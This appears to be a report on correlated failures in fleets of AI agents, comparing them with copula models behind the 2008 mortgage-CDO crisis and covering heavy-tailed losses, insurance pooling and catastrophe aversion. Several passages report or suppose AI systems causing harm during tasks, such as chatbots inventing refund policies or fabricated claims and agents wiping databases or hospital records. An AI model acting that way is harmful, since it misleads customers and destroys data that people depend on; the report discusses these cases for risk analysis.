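A Gaussian copula with ρ at 0.2 gives a borrower about a 10% chance of having a one-in-20 bad year when another borrower is having one. The chance falls to 3.4% for a one-in-100 year and 0.7% for a one-in-1,000 year.

Tail dependence is the limit of this probability as the years become more extreme. For a Gaussian copula, the limit is zero at any correlation below 1. The borrowers are still dependent at any finite threshold, and 0.7% is seven times what the probability would be if they were independent. But the worse one borrower's year is, the less likely a second borrower is to have one as bad.

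The Student t copula divides all the bell-curve numbers by a shared random quantity, which is occasionally close to zero and then makes every number extreme at once. With the same ρ and four degrees of freedom, a common setting, the probability levels off at about 13% instead of falling to zero. In a fleet whose instances fail only in common shocks, each of which makes half of them fail, the probability stays at 50% however rare the shocks are.

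### What happened to the triple-A ratings

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010). CDOs are pools of loans or bonds cut into tranches, and many held tranches of mortgage-backed securities. Of the $869 billion of mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006, 83% later lost that rating, according to a statement at one of the commission's hearings that appears in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*.

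However, a downgrade is a judgement about future losses, and the actual losses were often small. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) found that triple-A mortgage securities had lost 2.3% on average by 2013. The subprime ones, which held loans to people with poor credit, had lost only 0.42%, according to a passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating of triple-A securities was modest. Still, 2.3% is a lot for the safest grade. The rating agency Fitch assumed in its model that only 0.19% of triple-A corporate bonds would default at all within ten years.

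The CDOs built from the lower tranches of mortgage securities did far worse. Coval and colleagues report that 27 of 30 tranches of such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 fell from triple-A to junk. The FCIC's final report describes a manager with eight mortgage CDOs. Two defaulted on interest payments, even to holders of triple-A bonds, and the other six fell to junk. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, put the losses on mortgage CDOs at $34 billion for Citigroup, $33 billion for AIG, $26 billion for Merrill Lynch and $22 billion for UBS.

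So the ratings failed worst on the products whose safety depended most on loans not defaulting together.

### Calm data, wrong default rates and pools of pools

Subprime mortgage securities only began in the 1990s, and from then until the crisis US house prices rose almost without interruption. While prices are rising, a borrower who runs out of money can usually sell the house and repay the loan, so defaults are few and mostly reflect private troubles such as illness or divorce. Records from those years therefore contained very little information about what borrowers would do if prices fell everywhere.

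Standard & Poor's chose its correlations largely by judgement. In 2001 it set the correlation between two securities backed by the same type of loan at 0.3, the figure it also used for two companies in the same industry.

The same calm years made estimates of the average default rate too low. In March 2007, Fitch told an investment firm that its models relied on house prices continuing to rise by a few per cent a year. Fitch said the models "would break down completely" if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period. Lenders had also been accepting weaker borrowers, so even accurate records of past defaults would have understated the risk of newer loans.

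An error in the default rate can do as much damage as an error in correlation. The large-pool formula gives these chances that more than 20% of the loans default:

| Default probability of each loan | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 12% |

Doubling the default probability raises the chance of joint default almost as much as quadrupling the correlation ρ, and doing both raises it about a thousandfold. In real data, errors in the two inputs are hard to separate, because a nationwide fall in house prices raises the default rate by affecting all borrowers at once.

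CDOs built from tranches of other pools magnified both errors. Tranches rated below triple-A were hard to sell, and the FCIC explains that CDOs created new demand for them. By 2006, 55% of CDOs by value held other structured products, up from 2.6% in 1998.

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default over five years, then pooled the mezzanine tranches into a second CDO. The mezzanine tranche of the second CDO was rated triple-A. When they raised the default probability to 7.5%, its rating fell to BBB−, the lowest investment grade. At 10%, it lost half its expected value. The senior tranches of the original pools kept their triple-A rating at 7.5% and fell only to A+ at 10%. The simulation also treated defaults in different pools as unrelated, which understated the risk for mortgage pools because they all depended on US house prices.

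In Vasicek's model, pooling a second time achieves little because the first pooling has already averaged out the risks specific to each loan and left only the common factor, Y. Similarly, adding instances to a fleet does not lower its variance floor. Two very large pools of similar loans that depend on the same Y have the same loss rate every year. Their mezzanine tranches therefore fail in the same years, and a correlation of 0.3 between them is far too low.

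### Incentives

The companies that created these securities paid for the ratings. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest rating agencies increased their annual revenue from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex products. One analyst wrote in an internal email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

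Incentives also turned ordinary modelling errors into systematic ones. Standard & Poor's let anyone download its rating software, so the creator of a CDO could check its rating in advance. Two of the people MacKenzie and Spears interviewed had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce large triple-A tranches. A high yield usually means the market considers a security risky. The search therefore tended to pick securities whose risk the rating model underestimated, so the errors in a pool no longer cancelled out.

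### Did the formula cause the crisis?

MacKenzie and Spears, who drew on 114 interviews with people in and around the market, think the damage came mainly through the rating agencies, which mostly used one-period models older than Li's formula. *Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009) had blamed the formula for crippling the world financial system. Standard & Poor's adopted a method like Li's only in December 2005, and Fitch never did. The trading desks that did use the formula also lost money, in some cases a billion dollars, but destroying a global bank takes a loss of perhaps $20 billion to $50 billion.

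The people who built the models also knew they had flaws. Before the crisis, five modellers gave the researchers an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four were critical. One called it "fundamentally flawed". They had good reason to be critical, because a pool of loans should have one correlation, but modellers had to use a different figure for each tranche to match market prices. On some days in May 2005, after Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk, no correlation could reproduce the prices.

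Banks kept using the model because everyone else did. Traders at different banks needed a common language, and accountants and risk controllers trusted the market standard. The model also let traders count up to ten years of expected profit towards the current year's bonus.

This defence works better for Li than for the Gaussian copula, since the agencies' one-period models belonged to the same family. It also suggests that knowing a model's limits gives little protection when people's pay and procedures depend on the model. The lack of tail dependence was a flaw, but probably not the main one. With a default probability of 10% and a ρ of 0.2, the same formula would have put the chance of disaster in the example at 12%, too high for a triple-A rating.

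### How far the analogy holds for AI fleets

An operator who runs thousands of agents on different tasks and has seen few failures so far may conclude that a mass failure is almost impossible. Buyers of senior tranches reasoned in much the same way. In the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 instances, where a common shock comes once in 2,000 days on average, there is a 40% chance that five years pass without one. A model fitted to those five years would support the operator's conclusion.

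Like the beta-binomial, Vasicek's formula underestimates how often the worst days occur in this fleet, even when fitted to the fleet's true average and pairwise correlation. It predicts 4,000 or more failures on about one day in 7,300, but they actually occur on one day in 2,000. The formula assumes a common factor that worsens gradually, as an economy does, whereas a faulty update is either released or not.

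Pools of pools also have a counterpart among AI agents. Suppose an insurer covers a hundred companies, each with thousands of agents on the same model. Failures could rise at all hundred companies on the same day because their agents share that model. The insurer may still feel safe because it has a hundred separate customers, and each company's failure rate looks steady because it averages over so many agents.

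The biggest difference is that operators can test agents on demand. Nobody in 2005 could make house prices fall to see how many borrowers would default. An operator can put 10,000 copies of an agent through a simulated outage in an afternoon and count the failures, which measures p(Y) directly for one value of Y. Such tests don't show how often real outages will happen, and they can't cover situations that nobody has thought of.

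Operators can also stop or patch their agents, while a lender cannot withdraw a thirty-year mortgage because the economy has weakened. Stopping the agents helps if the damage takes hours to build up, but much less if it is done within a minute. Patching also makes the old version's record weaker evidence about the new one.

In other ways, operators know less than the banks did. Li could cite a Moody's study of corporate defaults going back to 1920, but agents have only a few years of history, spread over many different models. From about 2004, banks could also infer a correlation from the market prices of standard tranches, and the model's poor fit to those prices was a visible warning. Operators have no comparable market price for the risk that AI agents fail together.

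Nagaraj and Lee adapt the standard banking formula for expected loss to a single agent. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm spreads. They say the central open problem is fitting such models to data from real deployments.

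## How heavy is the tail of losses from AI agents?

Counts of failures don't measure how much damage each failure does, which varies enormously. A fleet's total loss can become extreme either because one failure does huge damage or because many ordinary failures happen at once.

### Two routes to an extreme total

Suppose each failure in the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 instances costs $1,000 on average, and the costs follow an exponential distribution. This distribution has a thin tail, so only one failure in 22,000 costs more than $10,000. If the fleet's ten daily failures are independent, the fleet loses about $10,000 a day and loses over $50,000 in a single day less than once in ten thousand years.

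On the one day in 2,000 when the common shock makes half the fleet fail, the fleet loses about $5 million, but the most expensive single failure that day almost certainly costs under $15,000.

Large losses can also occur without clustering. Suppose failures are independent and still cost $1,000 on average, but their costs have a heavy tail (a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.5, as defined below). A single failure costing over $5 million then happens about once in 500 years. A $50,000 cap on what any agent can spend or destroy would prevent that failure, but it would make almost no difference to the common shock.

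Firms' losses can be strongly correlated even when their agents fail independently. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes several firms that depend on the same software. Each firm's agents can fail independently, but a single agent that brings the software down can cost every firm income. If the agents cause 100 incidents a year on average, and each incident has an independent one in 1,000 chance of bringing the software down, the chance of at least one shared loss in a year is 9.5%.

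### The Pareto distribution and its tail index

In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (θ/x)^α, where θ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. Losses ten times as large are 10^α times rarer, whatever the starting size.

| Tail index | A loss ten times as large is | Share of total loss from the largest 1% of events | Mean | Variance |
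|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times rarer | 4.6% | 1.5 × θ | Finite |
| 1.5 | 32 times rarer | 22% | 3 × θ | Infinite |
| 1 | 10 times rarer | Typically 58% for 10,000 events, 70% for a million | Infinite | Infinite |

The variance of losses is infinite when the tail index is 2 or below, and the mean is infinite when it is 1 or below, although every individual loss is finite. When the mean is infinite, the average of past losses never settles, because eventually a new loss is large enough to pull it up. At an index of 1, the average is typically about 11 times the smallest loss after 10,000 events and about 16 times after a million.

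Such distributions can arise simply. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) give the example of dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1. The result has a tail index of 1.

Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, can be infinite when the mean loss is infinite. Value at risk, the loss that a fleet stays below with a chosen probability such as 99%, is always finite.

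### Fitting a tail above a threshold

Real losses rarely follow a Pareto distribution all the way down. Extreme value theory, which Jones and colleagues used to forecast rare model behaviour, offers a way to study only the largest ones. Under fairly general conditions, the amount by which a loss exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ).

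Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution, and if ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. An analyst picks a threshold, discards the losses below it, and finds the values of ξ and β that make the remaining losses most probable.

The chance of a very large loss depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ. Suppose the threshold and β are both $1 million. The chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds $11 million is one in 22,000 if ξ is 0, one in 36 if ξ is 0.5, and one in 11 if ξ is 1.

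The Hill estimator is a quick way to estimate the tail index. It averages the natural logarithms of the largest few losses, subtracts the logarithm of the smallest of those losses, and divides 1 by the result. If the five largest losses are $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $8 million and $16 million, the estimate is 0.72. Adding a sixth loss of $160 million would lower it to 0.50. Analysts typically use the largest 1% to 5% of losses and check that the estimate changes little when they include a few more or fewer.

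### Why pooling can stop helping

Insurance works because many customers' losses average out. Suppose n firms have independent losses with the same tail index, and each agrees to pay an equal share of the total. Each firm's share is very unlikely to exceed some huge amount x unless one firm alone loses more than n times x. Any of the n firms could suffer that loss, so the chance is about

n × (θ/nx)^α = n^(1−α) × (θ/x)^α.

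The last factor is the chance that a firm outside the pool loses more than x. For a pool of 100 firms, the factor in front of it is one in 10,000 at a tail index of 3 and one in ten at 1.5. At an index of 1 it is exactly 1, so the pool gives almost no protection against the largest losses. At 0.7 it is about 4, so joining the pool makes a ruinous loss about four times as likely.

*Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness* (Ibragimov, 2009) shows that diversification still reduces risk when tails are moderately heavy, but increases it when they are extremely heavy. Chen and Wang describe an even stronger result: when losses are independent and Pareto-distributed with an index of 1 or less, pooling raises the chance of exceeding every amount, so anyone who prefers smaller losses is better off not pooling.

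Ibragimov and Walden found in *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness* that a similar dividing line applies when common shocks link the losses. Pooling helps if the mean is finite and all the risks in the model are available to the pool, but it makes matters worse if the tail is extremely heavy.

A heavy tail can leave no insurer willing to sell coverage. In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden show how insurers might each refuse to cover a catastrophe even though the market as a whole has enough money to cover it. Trout and colleagues fear something similar for AI agents, because if the tail is heavy enough, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums.

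### Evidence from comparable harms

There seems to be no published tail index for losses from AI agents, so the available evidence comes from other kinds of loss. Chen and Wang collected these estimates from earlier studies:

| Type of loss | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Detected fraud in firms | 0.65 |
| Operational losses at banks | 0.7–1.2 |

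Operational losses may be the closest match to losses from AI agents, because they include staff errors and system faults. The estimates were below 1 for six of the eight lines of banking business they covered, though clearly below 1 for only two.

Firm sizes have a tail index of about 1. If a reckless agent could destroy a fixed share of the assets of the firm using it, losses across firms would have the same heavy tail. Large firms probably have better backups and stricter permissions, which would make the tail thinner.

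The cyber estimates are much less settled than the table suggests. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found signs of an infinite mean in nearly every business sector for losses from 2008 to 2020. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) estimated ξ at 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.37. That interval corresponds to a tail index from 0.73 to 1.8, so the data could not show whether the mean was finite. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reports an index of 0.19 for 9,015 losses. That is hard to believe, because it implies that a loss ten times as large would be only about one and a half times rarer.

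*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to correlated failure because it looks at cyber events with more than one victim. It used a language model to read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a common cause, which produced more than 150 events from over 5,000 claims. A manual check of 300 of the grouped claims found four errors.

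Events ten times as large were five to seven times rarer, implying a tail index of about 0.7 to 0.85. Henderson and colleagues extrapolate from this to expect an event 100 times as large as the biggest in those years about once in 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion. They measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year, because the claims did not give full economic losses. They acknowledge that two events with the same number of victims could differ tenfold in cost. The extrapolation also assumes that the largest events follow the same distribution as the small ones.

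Still, this is evidence that the number of victims can have a heavy tail even if each victim's loss is ordinary. Henderson and colleagues also note that the costly ransomware years of 2020 to 2022 consisted of separate losses at individual companies. Insurers absorbed these losses, and they worry more about an event that hits many companies at once.

Dollar figures for losses are available from decentralised finance, in which programs on a blockchain handle lending and trading. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, analysed 601 technical exploits from 2016 to 2026 that together cost $9.6 billion. Fewer than 50 of them accounted for about 80% of the losses. The fitted power law had an exponent of about 1.33.

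The figure of 1.33 is ambiguous. If it is the tail index, the mean loss is finite. But some software reports the exponent of the probability density, which is one higher, and in that case the tail index is only 0.33 and the mean is infinite. Neither value matches the data very well. A Pareto distribution with an index of 1.33 would put a little over half of all losses in the largest 50 exploits, and one with an index of 0.33 would put nearly all of them there. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.001 as support for the power law, but in the test that Henderson and colleagues use, a value that low is evidence against it.

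The choice of events matters even more. Elem and Talmon left out ten collapses, including the cryptocurrency Terra and the exchange FTX, because no emergency stop could have prevented them. That suits their question, but the ten collapses cost $61.8 billion, over six times as much as the 601 exploits combined. Thieves also look for the richest targets, which an agent making a mistake has no reason to do.

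### What AI incident records can and cannot show

Trout and colleagues argued in July 2026 that AI incidents are becoming rarer relative to use, while the worst ones are becoming more expensive. From 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents rose almost fourfold and their index of usage about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two data sources.

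The incident index combines press reports, lawsuits and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of banned accounts, which partly depends on how hard each company looks for misuse. There are only three yearly data points, and most of the usage measures concern consumer products. Trout and colleagues describe these weaknesses in detail and add that the ratio gives no information about the distribution of losses.

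The paper's evidence for larger losses is a series of examples. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over fabricated claims in its AI search feature, which it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The examples also include wrongful death suits. Some of these are allegations that no court has decided, and none involves an agent destroying something by mistake. Many of the paper's contributors also work for insurers, which would benefit from demand for AI insurance.

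Even a real rise in the largest loss would not show that the tail had become heavier. If the number of incidents a year quadrupled and the tail index was 0.7, the year's largest loss would typically be about seven times as big, even if the distribution of loss sizes stayed the same.

Newer datasets have many more incidents but still do not record losses in money. The MIT AI Incident Tracker had 1,498 incidents in June 2026, according to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026). The tracker rates each incident's severity for ten types of harm. These ratings rank incidents but do not show whether a severe incident cost twice or a thousand times as much as a moderate one, and a tail index depends on that ratio. Only 314 of the incidents fall mainly under safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, compared with 567 under malicious actors.

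*RiskNet* (2026) is far larger, with about 265,000 news reports of specific events. It finds a heavy tail in the number of reports per incident, which measures press attention rather than losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which proposes a way to insure AI agents, uses cyber and software losses only to check that its range of severities is plausible. It does not estimate how often real claims would occur.

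Insurance claims would be a better source, and researchers could sort them with the method Henderson and colleagues used. But Trout and colleagues say over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that do not mention AI, so many claims may never record that an agent was responsible.

### Could a threshold create a heavy tail?

Without loss data, one could try to predict the tail from how AI systems fail. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a hypothetical system with a control parameter that fluctuates at random, such as its computing resources or the strength of attacks on it. The system stays near a safe state and causes no loss while the parameter is below a critical value. Above that value, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one.

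Whether the losses have a heavy tail depends on the size of the jump near the threshold. Let d be the distance by which the parameter passes the threshold. If the loss is proportional to 1/dᵐ, the worst losses occur just past the threshold. Very small values of d are roughly equally likely, so the tail index is 1/m. When m is 1, the mean loss is infinite, even though the parameter may vary only modestly.

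If the loss instead grows with d, a huge loss requires the parameter to go far past the threshold. The losses then have a heavy tail only if the parameter does too.

Perrier's proof assumes that the jump becomes infinitely large at the threshold, but in his main example, a simple kind of tipping point called a fold, the jump grows with the square root of d. The theorem also implies that the chance of exceeding a very large loss approaches the chance of crossing the threshold at all. This cannot be true if losses are finite, because the chance of exceeding an amount must fall towards zero as the amount grows. The paper contains no data and does not specify what the control parameter would be in a real AI system. It describes a possible mechanism but gives no reason to expect any particular tail index.

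### Building a loss distribution from scenarios

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes, many of which nobody has yet imagined. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate each one's probability and cost. Decision-makers would then combine the estimates, and the process would repeat. A US government programme already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In 2024, it gave them a scenario in which a radioactive car bomb explodes on a particular street corner in Atlanta, with details including the wind speed, and asked them to estimate their likely losses.

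The basic model behind the proposal is a compound Poisson process. In this model, catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate, each causes a loss drawn from the same distribution, and the total is the sum of those losses. The losses are assumed to be independent of each other and of how often catastrophes arrive. For a fleet of agents, each common shock would therefore have to count as one event with one large loss, because counting the 5,000 failures separately would remove the clustering. Carpenter and colleagues accept that some events will remain unimagined, so the total leaves out losses from those events.

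Another option, suggested by Perrier (2025) in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, is to start from the known losses of a similar process without AI and add a small probability of an extreme loss drawn from a generalised Pareto distribution. Experts choose that probability and the distribution's shape parameter ξ, and revise both as data come in.

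The estimated average cost of a failure can depend almost entirely on the value chosen for ξ. Suppose ordinary failures cost $1,000 on average, and 1% of failures are extreme, with β at $100,000. The average cost of a failure is then about $3,000 if ξ is 0.5, about $11,000 if ξ is 0.9, and infinite if ξ is 1.

### Do limits on losses solve the problem?

No company can lose more than it has, plus whatever it owes to others, so the average loss can't actually be infinite. It can still be hard to estimate, because it may depend heavily on where the limit is. Suppose the smallest loss is $1,000 and the tail index is 0.7. If no loss can exceed $1 billion, the average is about $208,000. If the limit is $100 billion, the average is about $835,000. An insurer would have to charge four times as much under the higher limit because of losses above $1 billion, which nobody has yet seen. With a tail index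 of 1.5, the average is about $3,000 under either limit.

Pooling can also fail when losses have a limit. In *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, Ibragimov and Walden (2007) calculated limits high enough to guarantee this when the tail index is 0.85. For two firms, pooling is certain to raise the 99% value at risk if the limit is about 2,700 times one firm's value at risk. For 35 firms, the figure is about 25,000 times, so a firm with a 99% value at risk of $100,000 would need a possible loss of about $2.5 billion. A loss that large is plausible for a bank but not for a bakery. These bounds are cautious, so pooling may also fail with lower limits. For any given limit, though, pooling starts to help again once enough firms join.

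The scarcity of data is harder to overcome. The standard error of a Hill estimate is roughly the tail index divided by the square root of the number of losses used. With 50 large losses and a true index of 1.1, estimates would range from about 0.8 to 1.4, so the analyst could not tell whether the mean was finite. Even for much larger datasets, *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be certain that real losses come from a distribution with an infinite mean.

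For an operator with no large losses on record, a tail index borrowed from cyber insurance could do more harm than good. The resulting reserve would look exact, and people might stop asking where the number came from. Stating a stress scenario is more honest, because anyone can see and dispute the assumptions. For example, the operator could suppose that half its agents delete their working databases within an hour, price the repairs from known costs, and check whether it could pay. The scenario gives no probability, so an insurer could not set a premium from it alone.

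## Do simultaneous harms count for more than the same harms spread over time?

People who call simultaneous failures worse may be making a factual claim that a thousand failures in one day do more damage than a thousand spread over a year, which depends on repair teams, backups and money. Or they may be making a value judgement that the same amount of damage is worse when it comes all at once. That judgement affects how much an operator or regulator should pay to prevent a mass failure, even after counting all the damage it would do.

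### Waiting for repair

Suppose a response team can clear ten incidents a day. If one incident arrives each day for a year, the team clears each within hours. If all 365 arrive on one morning, clearing them takes 36.5 days.

In the first case, each incident stays open for a tenth of a day, which adds up to 36.5 incident-days over the year. In the second, the last incident alone stays open for 36.5 days, and the total is about 6,680 incident-days. If an open incident costs $200 a day in lost business, the delay costs $7,300 in the first case and about $1.3 million in the second.

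If n incidents reach a team at once and the team clears c a day, the incidents stay open for a total of about n²/(2c) incident-days. Twice as many incidents would therefore cause four times the total delay, and doubling the size of the team would only cut that in half.

Failures with a shared cause may be quicker to repair, though, because the team has to diagnose them only once. At ten repairs in an eight-hour day, each takes 48 minutes. If diagnosis takes 40 of those minutes, a team that reuses its first diagnosis could clear all 365 incidents in about six days. Reusing a diagnosis saves less time when the repairs themselves are slow, as they were after the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when diagnosis was easy but machines had to be repaired by hand. A company can borrow staff from elsewhere, but this is harder if the same model has failed at hundreds of companies that day.

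### Convex damage

A damage curve shows the total damage for each possible number of failures in a day. If the curve is convex, each extra failure adds more damage than the one before. Expected damage then depends on both the average number of failures and how much they cluster.

For example, let the damage from n failures be an + bn². The average of n² is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

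expected damage = a × mean + b × (mean² + variance).

Correlation leaves the mean number of failures unchanged but raises the variance, and so raises the expected damage.

Repair delays can make the total cost rise faster than the number of failures. Suppose each failure costs $1,000 to repair, plus $400 for every day it stays open, and the team clears 20 a day. If each day's failures are treated as a separate batch, a batch of n failures costs about $1,000n + $10n². The table applies this cost curve and two others to the two fleets of 10,000 instances from earlier sections. Both fleets average ten failures a day, but one has independent failures and the other has a common shock that makes half the fleet fail on one day in 2,000.

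| Damage curve | Average daily damage, independent | Average daily damage, common shock |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per failure | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 per failure, plus $10n² for delay | $11,100 | $136,000 |
| $1,000 per failure, up to $100,000 a day | $10,000 | $7,550 |

The middle row understates the harm from the shock because ordinary failures would keep joining the queue. With 7.5 new failures a day, the team would need 400 days to clear the 5,000 from the shock.

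In the last row, clustering reduces the expected damage. Damage could be capped like this if all the agents worked on one database, which can be destroyed only once. The claim that simultaneous failures do more damage therefore requires the damage curve to be convex over the relevant range. Real curves probably steepen once failures overwhelm the repair team, then flatten when there is little left to lose.

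### Substitutes, backups and solvency

Convexity can also arise when simultaneous failures remove what normally limits the damage. Suppose a town has ten pharmacies, each using an agent to handle prescriptions, and each agent is down one day in 100. If the agents go down on different days, customers can go to another pharmacy. If they all go down on the same day, nobody in town can fill a prescription, even though each agent is still down only one day in 100.

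Simultaneous failures can also make a loss permanent. A company that loses either its live database or its backup can restore it from the other in an afternoon, but it can't recover the data if it loses both at once. If one agent wipes the database on one day in 1,000, and another independently wipes the backup on one day in 1,000, the company loses both on the same day about once in a million days. If the two agents are copies that always fail together, it loses both on one day in 1,000. Christiano fears an automation failure that passes the same kind of threshold, beyond which recovery is impossible, on a far larger scale.

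A company can also run out of money. Suppose a company worth $3 million has 50 agent failures a year at $10,000 each. It can pay the $500,000 out of its revenue. If the failures instead come in batches of 1,000, once every 20 years on average, a batch costs $10 million and bankrupts the company. Its employees lose their jobs, and its customers and creditors bear the other $7 million.

The owners, however, lose at most $3 million in a bankruptcy, or an average of $150,000 a year, while steady failures cost them $500,000 a year. Limited liability can therefore give them a financial reason to prefer failures that happen all at once.

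Different kinds of harm can together exhaust society's ability to respond. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives this as one way that cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and other harms from AI might do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Its example is Covid in the UK, which at its peak left the health system little spare capacity for anything else. A series of disasters can also cause disaster fatigue, in which people become defeatist and institutions work less well.

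Bales adds that AI could cause more accidental harm than the people it replaces even if it makes fewer mistakes, because one failure might bring down a whole interconnected system. He argues only that such a crisis is plausible enough to take seriously, and he deliberately focuses on interactions that make things worse. The harms he describes only have to overlap, not start on the same day. For example, repair staff might still be busy in April with a failure from March.

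### The same deaths, differently spread

Most research on the value judgement concerns deaths. Researchers separate it from the factual claim by keeping the expected number of deaths the same and varying only the spread of possible outcomes. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less spread-out of two such distributions. Someone with this preference would choose one certain death over a 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths.

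Intuitions about whether simultaneous harms are worse depend on the case. The US President and Vice President don't travel together, so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly when one of four aircraft has a dangerous defect and nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves. If each takes a different aircraft, one will be on the defective aircraft and the others will be bereaved. Flying together gives them a three in four chance that nobody dies and almost no chance of bereavement.

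The President and Vice President should travel separately so that if one dies, the other can take over. This is the argument about substitutes again, so the example does not show that two deaths are worse just because they happen together.

### Keeney's conflict between equity and catastrophe aversion

Many people also think that risks should be shared equally. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that this preference conflicts with catastrophe aversion. The conflict already appears with two people whose risks of death are independent:

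| Individual risks | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 5% | 80.75% | 18.5% | 0.75% |
| 10% and 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both rows. But sharing the risk equally raises the chance that nobody dies and the chance that both people die, so anyone who wants equal risks has to accept a more catastrophic distribution.

To see why in general, let u(d) be the value placed on an outcome with d deaths, and let p and q be the two risks. If p + q stays fixed, the expected value depends on the risks only through the term

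p × q × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)].

The product p × q is largest when the risks are equal. Preferring equal risks therefore requires the bracket to be positive, which means a second death matters less than the first. Catastrophe aversion requires the bracket to be negative.

People's choices have varied between studies. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, found that most people showed catastrophe aversion. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 participants would sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others rather than have all 100 face independent 1% risks of death. The independent risks have the same expected number of deaths but a 26% chance of two or more. In a later replication by other researchers, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

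Keeney's proof assumes independent risks. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2018) notes that the assumption limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes, and extends the analysis to dependent risks.

This matters for copies of an agent because an operator can make them less likely to fail together without changing any customer's own risk. Equity of risk is then no reason to object, but it becomes one again if the operator protects most customers by always exposing the same few to untested versions.

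Concern for equal outcomes, by contrast, favours harms that people share. A business that loses a week's records may suffer less if its competitors lose theirs too. Rheinberger and Treich cite an experiment in which people would pay more to insure against losses uncorrelated with other people's than against correlated ones, which suggests that they minded shared losses less.

### Should large accidents get extra weight?

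One proposal is to set the social cost of an accident that kills N people at N^α. With α at 1.2, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as about 251 accidents that kill one person each. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argue that no formula based only on the number of deaths is adequately justified, partly because accidents also serve as signals of future risk. If a single agent wipes a hospital's records without any unusual provocation, the failure might reveal a flaw in a million other instances. A thousand failures caused by a bug the developer has already fixed might reveal much less about future risk.

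Surveys don't offer much support for an α above 1 either. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 point towards accepting catastrophe, three point towards avoiding it and three are mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, 67% of respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the opposite.

But the wording of the question can reverse people's answers. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would leave exactly 400 dead, and the other had a two in three chance of leaving all 600 dead. 78% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but 72% chose the certain outcome when the same options were described in terms of lives saved. People also find it hard to feel the difference between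 large numbers of deaths, so some of their apparent acceptance of catastrophe may be numbness rather than considered judgement.

Regulators have had to choose a rule anyway. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based its criteria on the risk from industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. It warned that these criteria may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

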